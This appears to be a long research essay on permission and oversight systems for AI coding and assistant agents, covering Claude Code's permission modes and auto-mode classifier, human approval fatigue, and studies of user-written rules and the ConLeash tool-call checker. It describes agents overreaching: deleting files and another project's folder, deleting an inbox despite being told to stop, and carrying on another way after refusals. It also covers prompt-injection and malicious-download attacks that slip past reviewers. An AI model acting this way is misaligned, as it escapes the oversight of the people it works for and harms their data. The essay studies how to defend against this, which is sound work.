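All these methods rely on a person making the choice. Roesner and colleagues built a system in which no app can generate input for another, and Viana and Le describe a "physical tap" as a trusted signal of what the user wants. But people also use software that operates the screen for them, such as voice control for those who can't use a mouse, and AI agents now carry out tasks in browsers. PPC Land (2026) reports that in May Google announced a public trial of WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets websites offer functions for agents to call directly.

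A click made by software shows only what the software selected. If a malicious web page persuades an agent to attach a tax return instead of a photo, the file picker will treat the tax return as the user's choice. Long Zheng's 2009 demonstration against the Windows 7 prompts exploited a similar weakness.

An operating system could reject all software-generated clicks, but that would also block programs the user had asked to click on their behalf. If it accepts software-generated clicks, it needs other evidence that the user wanted to give access.

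## Claude Code's move from manual approval to automated review

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and edits. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a classifier reviews risky actions, and the user sees few prompts. Anthropic based the change partly on an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

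### Six permission modes

Claude Code has six permission modes. Users can choose one when they start a session and switch between most of them by pressing Shift+Tab.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | A prompt before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Reading, edits and common file commands in the project folder | Prompts for other commands, and edits to review afterwards |
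| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | A written plan to accept or send back before any editing starts |
| Auto | Whatever the user's rules and the classifier allow | Usually no prompts, but a notice when the classifier blocks something |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions the user approved in advance | No prompts, because Claude Code refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Almost no prompts |

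The developer who asked Claude Code to fix a test and clean up afterwards would see a prompt before `rm -r tmp` runs in Manual mode, but not in Accept edits mode, because Anthropic includes deletion inside the project folder among the file commands that Accept edits approves. Someone who chose that mode to avoid approving each edit might not expect it to approve deletions too.

Even Bypass permissions mode normally asks before running a command that would delete the user's home directory or another critical folder. In a terminal, Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes, so an unattended session can carry on with other work.

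### Approvals, broad rules and sessions without checks

Users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, slightly above the rates Microsoft recorded for Vista. The users and the commands may both have changed, so the rise doesn't show that people became less careful. Auto mode had also been available as an alternative since its release as a research preview in late March, according to Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026).

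By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, but users also ask for changes to a plan by rejecting it, so someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. They have much less reason to want changes to a command that runs the tests.

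Prompt data also leave out everyone who has found a way to avoid prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that allowed shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Users with such rules gave up most of the protection that prompts provide. They made up about a quarter of active users if the percentages cover only people who wrote rules, or nearly half, and so almost everyone who wrote a rule, if the percentages cover all active users.

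A quarter of interactive sessions started in Bypass permissions mode, which turns the checks off. So when Anthropic decided to change the default, the realistic alternative to automated review was often no review.

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully and a fifth said they approve by default, but 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time. In the accompanying interviews, one person described worrying about permissions at first but said they "stopped caring" as the requests kept looking similar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

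Practitioners also said they check some requests more closely than others, especially requests to write, delete or gain extra rights (76.6%) and requests they hadn't expected (63.6%). This is a reasonable way to handle a long series of mostly harmless prompts. The researchers recruited volunteers through contacts and online forums, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

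### Fewer prompts with a sandbox

Anthropic first tried to reduce the number of prompts while still having a person answer them. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. Commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and any program the command starts.

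Both limits are necessary. An agent with unrestricted network access could send the user's login keys to an attacker, and one that could change any file could tamper with the system and escape the network limit. Within these limits, Claude Code doesn't need to ask about each command. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

The remaining prompts should also be more worth reading. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful and that all 5 reach outside the sandbox. Cutting prompts by 84% would leave 160, and the harmful share would rise from 0.5% to about 3%. But the 84% figure measures the drop in interruptions rather than in harm, and the sandbox doesn't protect the project's own files.

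The sandbox takes more work to maintain, because users have to configure it for each new tool that needs wider access. By default, Claude Code can also offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a tired user may approve such a request, although a stricter setting removes the offer.

### Whether experienced users stop watching

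People who approve everything automatically may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users ran Claude Code with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

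Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* objects that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. But most turns presumably need no intervention, so that figure doesn't show whether users were watching.

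The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude Code being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these reasons concern getting the work done, and none is specifically about a dangerous action.

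Interrupting also comes too late to prevent some harms. A user who is watching can stop a long rewrite that is going wrong, but `rm -r tmp` finishes before anyone can react. Anthropic acknowledges that this supervision is fallible, because the user must be technical and attentive enough to notice the problem, and that it becomes less effective when several agents work at once. The usage figures are evidence that many experienced users monitor the quality of the work, but much weaker evidence that those users protect themselves from harmful commands.

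### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through a series of checks, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

1. Apply the user's standing rules.
2. Allow most reading, and edits inside the project folder, except edits to sensitive files such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. Send other actions to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
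4. If the classifier blocks the action, give Claude Code the reason so that it can look for a safer way.

Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as those allowing every shell command or every Python program, because they would let dangerous actions skip the classifier. These rules have no effect until the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules still apply, so if the developer in the earlier example had chosen "don't ask again" for `npm test`, that command would run without review. Anthropic provides a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier even if a narrow rule allows them, which delays each command.

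The classifier is a language model that judges what an action would do and whether the user authorized it. It receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Leaving these out also removes useful context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

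Users can authorize most of the actions that the classifier blocks by default if they ask for them specifically. These actions include deploying software to production, deleting large amounts of cloud storage and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. For example, "force-push this branch" permits a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. By the same logic, the developer's request to clean up afterwards shouldn't authorize deleting a `tmp` folder with the only copy of the sample data.

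Auto mode blocks some actions whatever the user says in the conversation. The built-in rule of this kind covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination that the user hasn't listed as trusted. To send them there, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users and administrators can add more rules of this kind, but anyone who writes a new list without the defaults accidentally removes the built-in rule.

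Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier enforces these limits by rereading the conversation before each decision. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and lose the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a standing rule for anything that must never happen.

### Mistakes, blocked actions and the return to manual approval

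The classifier checks an action in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second reasons about it at greater length. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases of overreach, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force-push.

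Most blocks are probably mistakes, even with a low rate of false alarms. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions for each harmful one that came up. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure would be better evidence if Anthropic had reported how many of the blocks were correct.

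A wrong block usually does little harm, because Claude Code can try something else. But users may not be able to tell whether the new attempt avoids the problem that led to the block. After one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still doing what the refusals were meant to prevent. The researchers want agents to let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

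Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This stops an agent from trying variations until one gets through. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about which servers or storage the user's company trusts. Users who learn this will expect the prompt to be another false alarm, although it may be the rare case of an agent persistently trying to do harm.

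### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew that the company was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

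The testers refused 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only the testers or only the classifier caught the command, and the other numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
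| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers would have had to keep answering every prompt to catch those six.

In this experiment, testers refused 14.6% of the planted commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they were a weak second check on the commands it missed. The difference is unlikely to be chance if the commands varied widely, and it suggests that commands that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, one or two difficult ones could account for much of this result and much of the classifier's miss rate.

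Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. The drop looks like habituation or approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. If testers who approved quickly got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented late in the sessions, and some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts.

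Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the beginning. The students in the three-week phone experiment did far better at first, but unlike the testers, they had learned a list of what to reject. The testers also may not have thought of refusing commands as part of the job.

The testers also had little to lose, because a command that would be disastrous on their own laptops may look harmless in an environment that will be deleted at the end of the day. Those who wanted to finish a paid task also had a reason to keep going. Some participants in laboratory tests of browser warnings took risks for the same reasons. On their own projects, the testers would probably have refused more than 13.6%.

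They probably wouldn't have come close to 89%, since that would take more than six times as many refusals. The experiment is therefore fairly convincing evidence that the classifier catches obviously dangerous commands more often than a typical person working through routine prompts. It doesn't show that the classifier does better than someone who reads every command carefully, because an average over 1,053 people can hide a careful minority.

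Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers in this experiment refused harmless commands, or how often the classifier would have blocked such commands in the same sessions. The separate test on employees' actions suggests that the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, so it didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for damage in actual use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

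This comparison uses real projects, where people had something to lose, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional, and people may have used manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each command himself. If many people do the same, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious accidents even if the person is the better reviewer.

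The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode led to six seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 100 sessions with manual approval and 250 in auto mode. The shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, flagged or unflagged. The grader may also add bias because it is a model and could overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

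However, Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode, according to Vorwerck, so a session may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode greatly increases harm, but it can't show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

### Willison's doubts and Anthropic's advice on production systems

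The day after Anthropic's August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that auto mode was clearly better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he was concerned that the classifier had let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Outside firms had attacked auto mode and found that it stopped most of their attempts, but Anthropic had commissioned that work.

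Willison also described an attack that he thought no classifier could catch. A software package comes with instructions to download some files before running its tests, but the download tool is malicious. The text of the command looks like ordinary project setup, so a person would have trouble spotting the attack too. Willison therefore prefers to limit what an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision does less damage. A sandbox does this, and users can combine one with auto mode.

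Anthropic claims less for the classifier than the experiment might suggest. At launch, it described the classifier as a great improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review Claude Code's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

This advice seems to conflict with an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The two are compatible if people pay more attention to a few prompts about a live database than to the fiftieth routine prompt of the day. Salerno and colleagues found that 70.1% of practitioners said they oversee agents more closely when the work is important or risky, but nobody has tested whether this extra attention catches more harmful commands.

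Users can keep some decisions for themselves without leaving auto mode. A standing rule can require a prompt for a particular kind of command, and the classifier can't override it. Some users keep control of actions that affect someone else and are hard to take back. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code but reviews comments on colleagues' work before they go out.

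Auto mode allows most edits in the folder where the session is running without checking them with the classifier, on the grounds that users can review and reverse them through version control. This is reasonable for someone who commits their work regularly and looks at the changes. Someone who does neither might not notice the kind of overreach that one practitioner in the October study described, in which an agent with access to a whole workspace was asked to change one project and changed others too.

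### Changes since October 2026

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. By late November, it was also the default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, including those for large companies. Anyone who had chosen another default keeps it. Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law still start in Manual mode. Automated scripts do too, and when running in them, Claude Code refuses any action that would need a prompt.

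Some later changes make automated review stricter. Since 30 October, users can't approve a blocked action from the list of recent blocks unless they can read the whole command, according to Anthropic. Since 6 November, if a user has turned off usage reporting and Anthropic's servers can't check an action, Claude Code normally asks the user or refuses. Previously, it sent a separate request to the classifier.

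Another change gives the agent more freedom. Since 9 November, extensions that Claude Code writes for the user have turned on without a prompt in auto mode. These extensions can also make tool calls without a prompt, even if the user has a standing rule that requires one. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply.

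## An experiment with permission rules written in advance

Claude Code's standing rules mostly refer to commands such as `git push`, which mean little to people who don't write software. In August 2026, Ting Yan instead tested rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. People who set these rules before a simulated day of agent work blocked about 40% of the agent's overreach, while people who judged every action separately blocked about 60%. Most of the rules required the agent to ask first, and people then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about.

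### The case for deciding in advance

An agent that books travel, reads email and makes payments uses tools from many companies, and their technical names may not reveal which tools spend money or expose private data. A rule such as "never delete anything" covers every tool, and the user can set it before the agent is waiting for an answer. Software can also enforce the rule, whereas an agent may ignore an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan's account of the experiment, cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

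Yan recruited American adults online, excluded people who worked in the software industry, and paid each participant $10 for about 11 minutes. The analysis covers 113 of them. Participants first answered eight questions, two for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each example action, they said whether the assistant should do it automatically, ask first or never do it.

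Participants then supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to finishing plans for a trip. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. Each action came with a plain description that included the data, recipient or amount involved.

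Thirty-four people used manual approval, allowing or refusing each action themselves. Another 35 set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of action. The remaining 44 had automated review, in which a model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participant.

Yan fixed the model's decisions before the study, so everyone in this group got the same decisions and chance variation in the model couldn't affect the comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each action once, based on a neutral description of the action, the participant's task, what the assistant had been asked to do at that point and the scene just before. It could allow an action or refer it to the participant, but not block it. It allowed eight required actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.

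The model therefore allowed no overreach on its own, but people made the final decision each time. Claude Code's classifier can block an action itself, so this group's results don't show how much overreach that kind of review would stop.

### Fewer prompts but more overreach

| | Manual approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | At most 97.1% |
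| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 97.1% is an upper limit because "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions in that group, and participants may have refused others when asked. Yan reports that completion stayed high with all three methods.

After adjustment for differences between actions, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people with manual approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). That amounts to about 1.4 more unblocked overreach actions per person in a single day. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

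People with manual approval refused about 60% of overreach but only 6% of required actions, so they could often tell the two apart. They did much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of planted commands. The plain descriptions may have helped, but more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, and participants had been told that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted.

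People's own "allow" and "never" rules removed only two of the seven prompts saved per person. The other five would have been for routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, which ran automatically whatever rules people chose because they didn't belong to any of the four kinds.

People saved time by answering fewer prompts, but setting the rules took about 31 seconds, which used up most of that saving. The remaining saving of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. On a second day with the same rules, people might save about 45 seconds, because they wouldn't have to set the rules again.

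### Why people chose "ask"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four kinds of action.

This was often sensible, because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for sending information would have stopped the assistant from telling the user's roommate about the airport ride, while an "allow" rule would have let it post publicly about the trip. Someone who wants the message to the roommate but not the public post can't express that with a single firm rule.

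By contrast, both of the day's private-data actions, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, were overreach. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private data, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". If everyone had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%, without blocking any required action, but they couldn't have known this when they set the rule.

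Participants' answers to the questions before the task give some idea of how settled their views were. In 66 cases, a participant gave different answers to two examples of the same kind of action, and in 53 of those the participant chose "ask" as the rule. In another 22 cases, the participant answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, but chose the matching rule in only 11 and "ask" in 10. Some people apparently hesitated to commit to "allow" or "never" even after answering consistently, although two examples are thin evidence of a settled view.

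People who use agents at work may feel differently. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of software practitioners said they refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. The two studies asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But many practitioners had dealt with prompts for months, while Yan's participants chose their rules before seeing any. "Ask" might be less popular after a few weeks of interruptions.

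### What people did when the assistant asked

Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions (66.8%) that the "ask" rules sent to them for a decision. People with manual approval allowed 40.3% of overreach, and those with automated review allowed 46.1%. For each of the seven actions, people who had set their own rules had the highest approval rate, as in these three examples.

| Action | Approved with manual approval | Approved after an "ask" rule |
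|---|---:|---:|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Read the user's private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

The call to the airport was overreach but harmless, so approving it is hardly a failure. The gap remains when that call is excluded, with approval rates of 32% with manual approval and 61% after an "ask" rule.

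These approvals account for nearly all the lost protection. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the group with rules, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. If these participants had refused prompts about overreach as often as people with manual approval did, their group would have blocked about 61% of overreach actions in total, slightly more than the manual group.

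The approval rate was higher partly because of who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private data weren't asked about the private messages, so that figure leaves out the most cautious participants. But this can't be the main reason. Four people weren't asked about the public post because of their rules. Even if all four would have refused it, 15 of 35 people (43%) would have approved it, still twice the share with manual approval. Adjusting for people's answers before the task also narrowed the gap between those with rules and those with automated review only slightly, from 20.6 percentage points to 19.5.

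Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. People with rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for those with manual approval, though the mix of actions differed. The number of prompts probably isn't the cause either, since people with automated review saw about as few prompts as people with rules and approved much less overreach.

Perhaps the "ask" rule itself made the requests seem more acceptable. An assistant that asks before spending money is following the user's rule, which the user may take as a sign that it is behaving well. Some people may also have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't test either idea, because the study compared whole permission systems and didn't vary these features separately.

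In 56 cases, participants received a prompt about an action because their rule was "ask", even though they had answered "never" to a similar example in the opening questions. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, since a $12 travel insurance policy can look more reasonable than an unspecified purchase. But the prompt often failed to hold people to a limit they had stated a few minutes earlier.

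### Feeling in control

Participants reported high control with all three methods. Their ratings of control didn't differ reliably between methods, even though people with rules had let more overreach through. Ratings of effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system didn't differ reliably either. People with rules were in control in one sense, because they had personally approved most of the overreach. But a company that judged its permission system by asking users how much control they felt would miss the difference in protection.

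The equal ratings also count against another explanation for the higher approval rate. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether people disclose more sensitive information when they feel more in control of it. They warn that technology designed to protect people can increase their risks by making them feel more in control. If the rules in Yan's experiment had raised approvals this way, the people who set them should have reported more control than the others. But a single rating at the end of the task may have been too crude to detect the difference.

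Commercial agents can also give users less control than they appear to. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they couldn't find a way within the app to withdraw a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but when they reopened an old session, it still had the permission.

### Recruitment, stakes and enforcement

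The groups were small, and Yan didn't assign everyone at random. Only 16 of the first 94 usable participants had set rules, so Yan recruited more people for that condition alone. The main result already appeared among the first 94, where people with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people with manual approval.

The initial group sizes of 34, 44 and 16 are a concern, because such an uneven split would be very unlikely if each person had an equal chance of joining each group. The odds of assignment may have been unequal, or more people may have quit when asked to set rules. If more people quit, those who stayed might not be typical.

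As in Anthropic's experiment, participants had little to lose by approving an action. This applied to all three groups, so it casts more doubt on each group's rate than on the differences between groups. The study also lasted only one simulated day, so people had no chance to tighten a rule after a bad experience.

Firm rules would be harder to enforce in a real product. Yan had checked in advance which rule applied to each scripted action, but a real system has to work out which tools spend, send or delete. Yan built a separate classifier to do this using each tool's name, description and input format. In a test that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of other tools needlessly interrupted from 4% to 7%.

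### Rules drawn from earlier decisions

Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions they would be prompted about if they chose "ask", so that the choice is more informed. For actions that are easy to undo, the system could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. It could also look for patterns in people's answers and propose a rule for them to confirm.

Yan's results are a reason to be careful with that last idea, because a system that learned from these participants' answers would have learned to allow most overreach. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, so they aren't enough to show that someone wants the system to make the same decision in future. Requiring people to confirm a proposed rule would help only if they examined it more closely than they had the prompts.

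*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission assistants in three scenarios, using three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary of the evaluation, a rule that suited one case didn't necessarily fit a later one.

In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails a user to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the agent can't tell whether the sender is a relative. Suppose the user recognizes a cousin and allows the reply. If the agent turns this into a rule to share family plans with relatives who ask, it may later send them to a stranger who claims to be an uncle.

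Brigham and colleagues found that input from simulated users could significantly strengthen privacy and security. This need not contradict Yan's results, because the simulation shows what users' answers can achieve, not how often real people give good ones. Brigham and colleagues also concluded that designers must allow for permission fatigue, and that none of the six assistants worked best in every context.

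People also need a way to correct a rule that turns out to be wrong. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. Two others update their rules from users' decisions but give users no way to prevent or reverse these updates, so one hasty approval could affect later decisions indefinitely.

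## Narrower and predicted permissions for agent tool calls

When an agent asks to use a tool, many products offer "always allow", which covers every later use of that tool. Researchers have tried limiting each permission to particular files, recipients or actions, and reducing the number of prompts by predicting what people would decide. In its main test, a system called ConLeash caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. Another system predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. The commercial agents that two researchers tried in mid-2026 offered cruder choices, and one had no way in the app to withdraw access to a folder.

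### How one approval covers too much

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and services such as email or file storage. The application the user sees, called the host, controls whether a tool call may go ahead. The MCP specification requires hosts to get the user's consent first, but the protocol can't enforce this. It also has no mechanism for limiting consent to particular files or recipients, or for withdrawing it, so the maker of each host has to provide these controls.

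Many hosts record only the name of the approved tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who always allows a tool to read a source file has also allowed it to read a password file later, because both calls use the same tool. Some hosts can restrict the approval to one project, but while the agent is working in that project, an approved search tool can still search the user's whole home directory.

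People who know about this problem may choose "always allow" anyway. In a study by Li and colleagues, 13 of the 16 participants said they used it just to get rid of prompts.

### How ConLeash checks a call

ConLeash, which Li and colleagues built, sits between the host and the tools and describes every call in four ways.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What does the call read? | One file, a folder, anything on the computer, the agent's working memory, the local network or the internet |
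| Where does the output go? | Any of the same places |
| How sensitive is the data? | Sensitive or not |
| What does the call do? | Read, write, delete, or run a program |

The four answers form a boundary. Once the user has approved a boundary, later calls that fit inside it run without a prompt. A call c fits an approved boundary b only if it is no wider in any of the four respects:

input(c) ⊑ input(b), output(c) ⊑ output(b), sensitivity(c) ⊑ sensitivity(b) and effects(c) ⊑ effects(b)

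The symbol ⊑ means "is no wider than". Suppose the user has let the agent read ordinary files in a project folder. Reading another source file there is within that permission. Reading `.env` is not, because that file often holds sensitive data such as passwords. Deleting a source file is also outside the permission, because the user approved only reading.

When an agent makes a call outside every approved boundary, ConLeash prompts the user to choose how much to allow. If the agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user might allow that one file, everything in `lib` or everything in `src`. ConLeash saves a lasting choice as a rule for later calls. It also prompts the user if the most specific rules that cover a call conflict.

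ConLeash users can write prohibitions in ordinary language, before or during a session. A language model translates each one into a formal rule, which ConLeash tests on example calls before accepting it. No later approval can override these rules.

ConLeash also uses a language model to describe each call, and a conventional program then applies the rules. The same description always leads to the same decision, but a wrong description can cause a needless prompt or wrongly let a call through. Applying the rules took about 8 milliseconds, but describing a call took 4.69 seconds on average, so 100 calls would add nearly eight minutes. Li and colleagues expect to remove most of the delay by preparing descriptions in advance and reusing them.

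### A brochure and a price list

In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The user starts with a single rule that the agent must never send files from outside `/project/` to external recipients. The agent needs to email a brochure and look up prices.

| What the agent tries to do | If the user always allows each tool | With ConLeash |
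|---|---|---|
| Email the brochure | Prompt, after which all email is allowed | Prompt, with a choice of which files may go to whom |
| Search `/project/sales/` for the price list | Prompt, after which all searches are allowed | Prompt, and the user allows searches in that folder |
| Search the same folder again | Runs | Runs |
| Search `/home/` | Runs | Prompt |
| Compress a sensitive file from `/home/` and email it | Runs | Blocked without a prompt |

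Compressing a sensitive file changes its name and contents, so a check of the attachment alone could miss it. ConLeash marks the original file as sensitive and applies the same mark to anything made from it, a technique called taint tracking. If the agent runs a program whose effects ConLeash can't predict, ConLeash marks the output as sensitive to be safe.

The prohibition also limits the damage from a careless approval. If the user had allowed the search of `/home/`, ConLeash would still have blocked the email. But this protection exists only because the user thought of the rule beforehand.

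### Two tests of ConLeash

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls (3,538 calls in all) for 13 real MCP servers such as Slack and Gmail. A language model wrote the sequences and the researchers reviewed them. In most, the early calls established a permission and a later call went beyond it. ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that went too far.

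It caught every call that crossed an approved boundary, but missed 15 of the 356 that broke a user's prohibition. Some prohibitions depended on distinctions that its rule language couldn't express. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events because it had no way to tell a company's own email addresses from others. It can limit permissions in some ways, but not by time, as in "allow for today".

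For the second test, the researchers collected 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. The sessions contained 1,435 tool calls, and the researchers judged that 291 of these crossed a boundary. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 (95.5%). "Always allow" caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six.

Auto mode's classifier looks for dangerous actions, and many of the crossings were ordinary operations in a new place, such as writing to a different project's folder. Its low figure therefore doesn't measure how much harm it would prevent. Some crossings could still matter, though. In one session, auto mode allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder belonging to another.

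A more basic problem with both tests is that the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls it should catch. The results therefore show that it applies this definition accurately, but not that the calls it caught were harmful or that users would have wanted a prompt. In the real sessions, ConLeash would have prompted users about roughly one call in five, which is much better than prompting them about every call. But if nearly all of those calls were harmless, users might still learn to approve them by reflex.

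### What 16 people did with it

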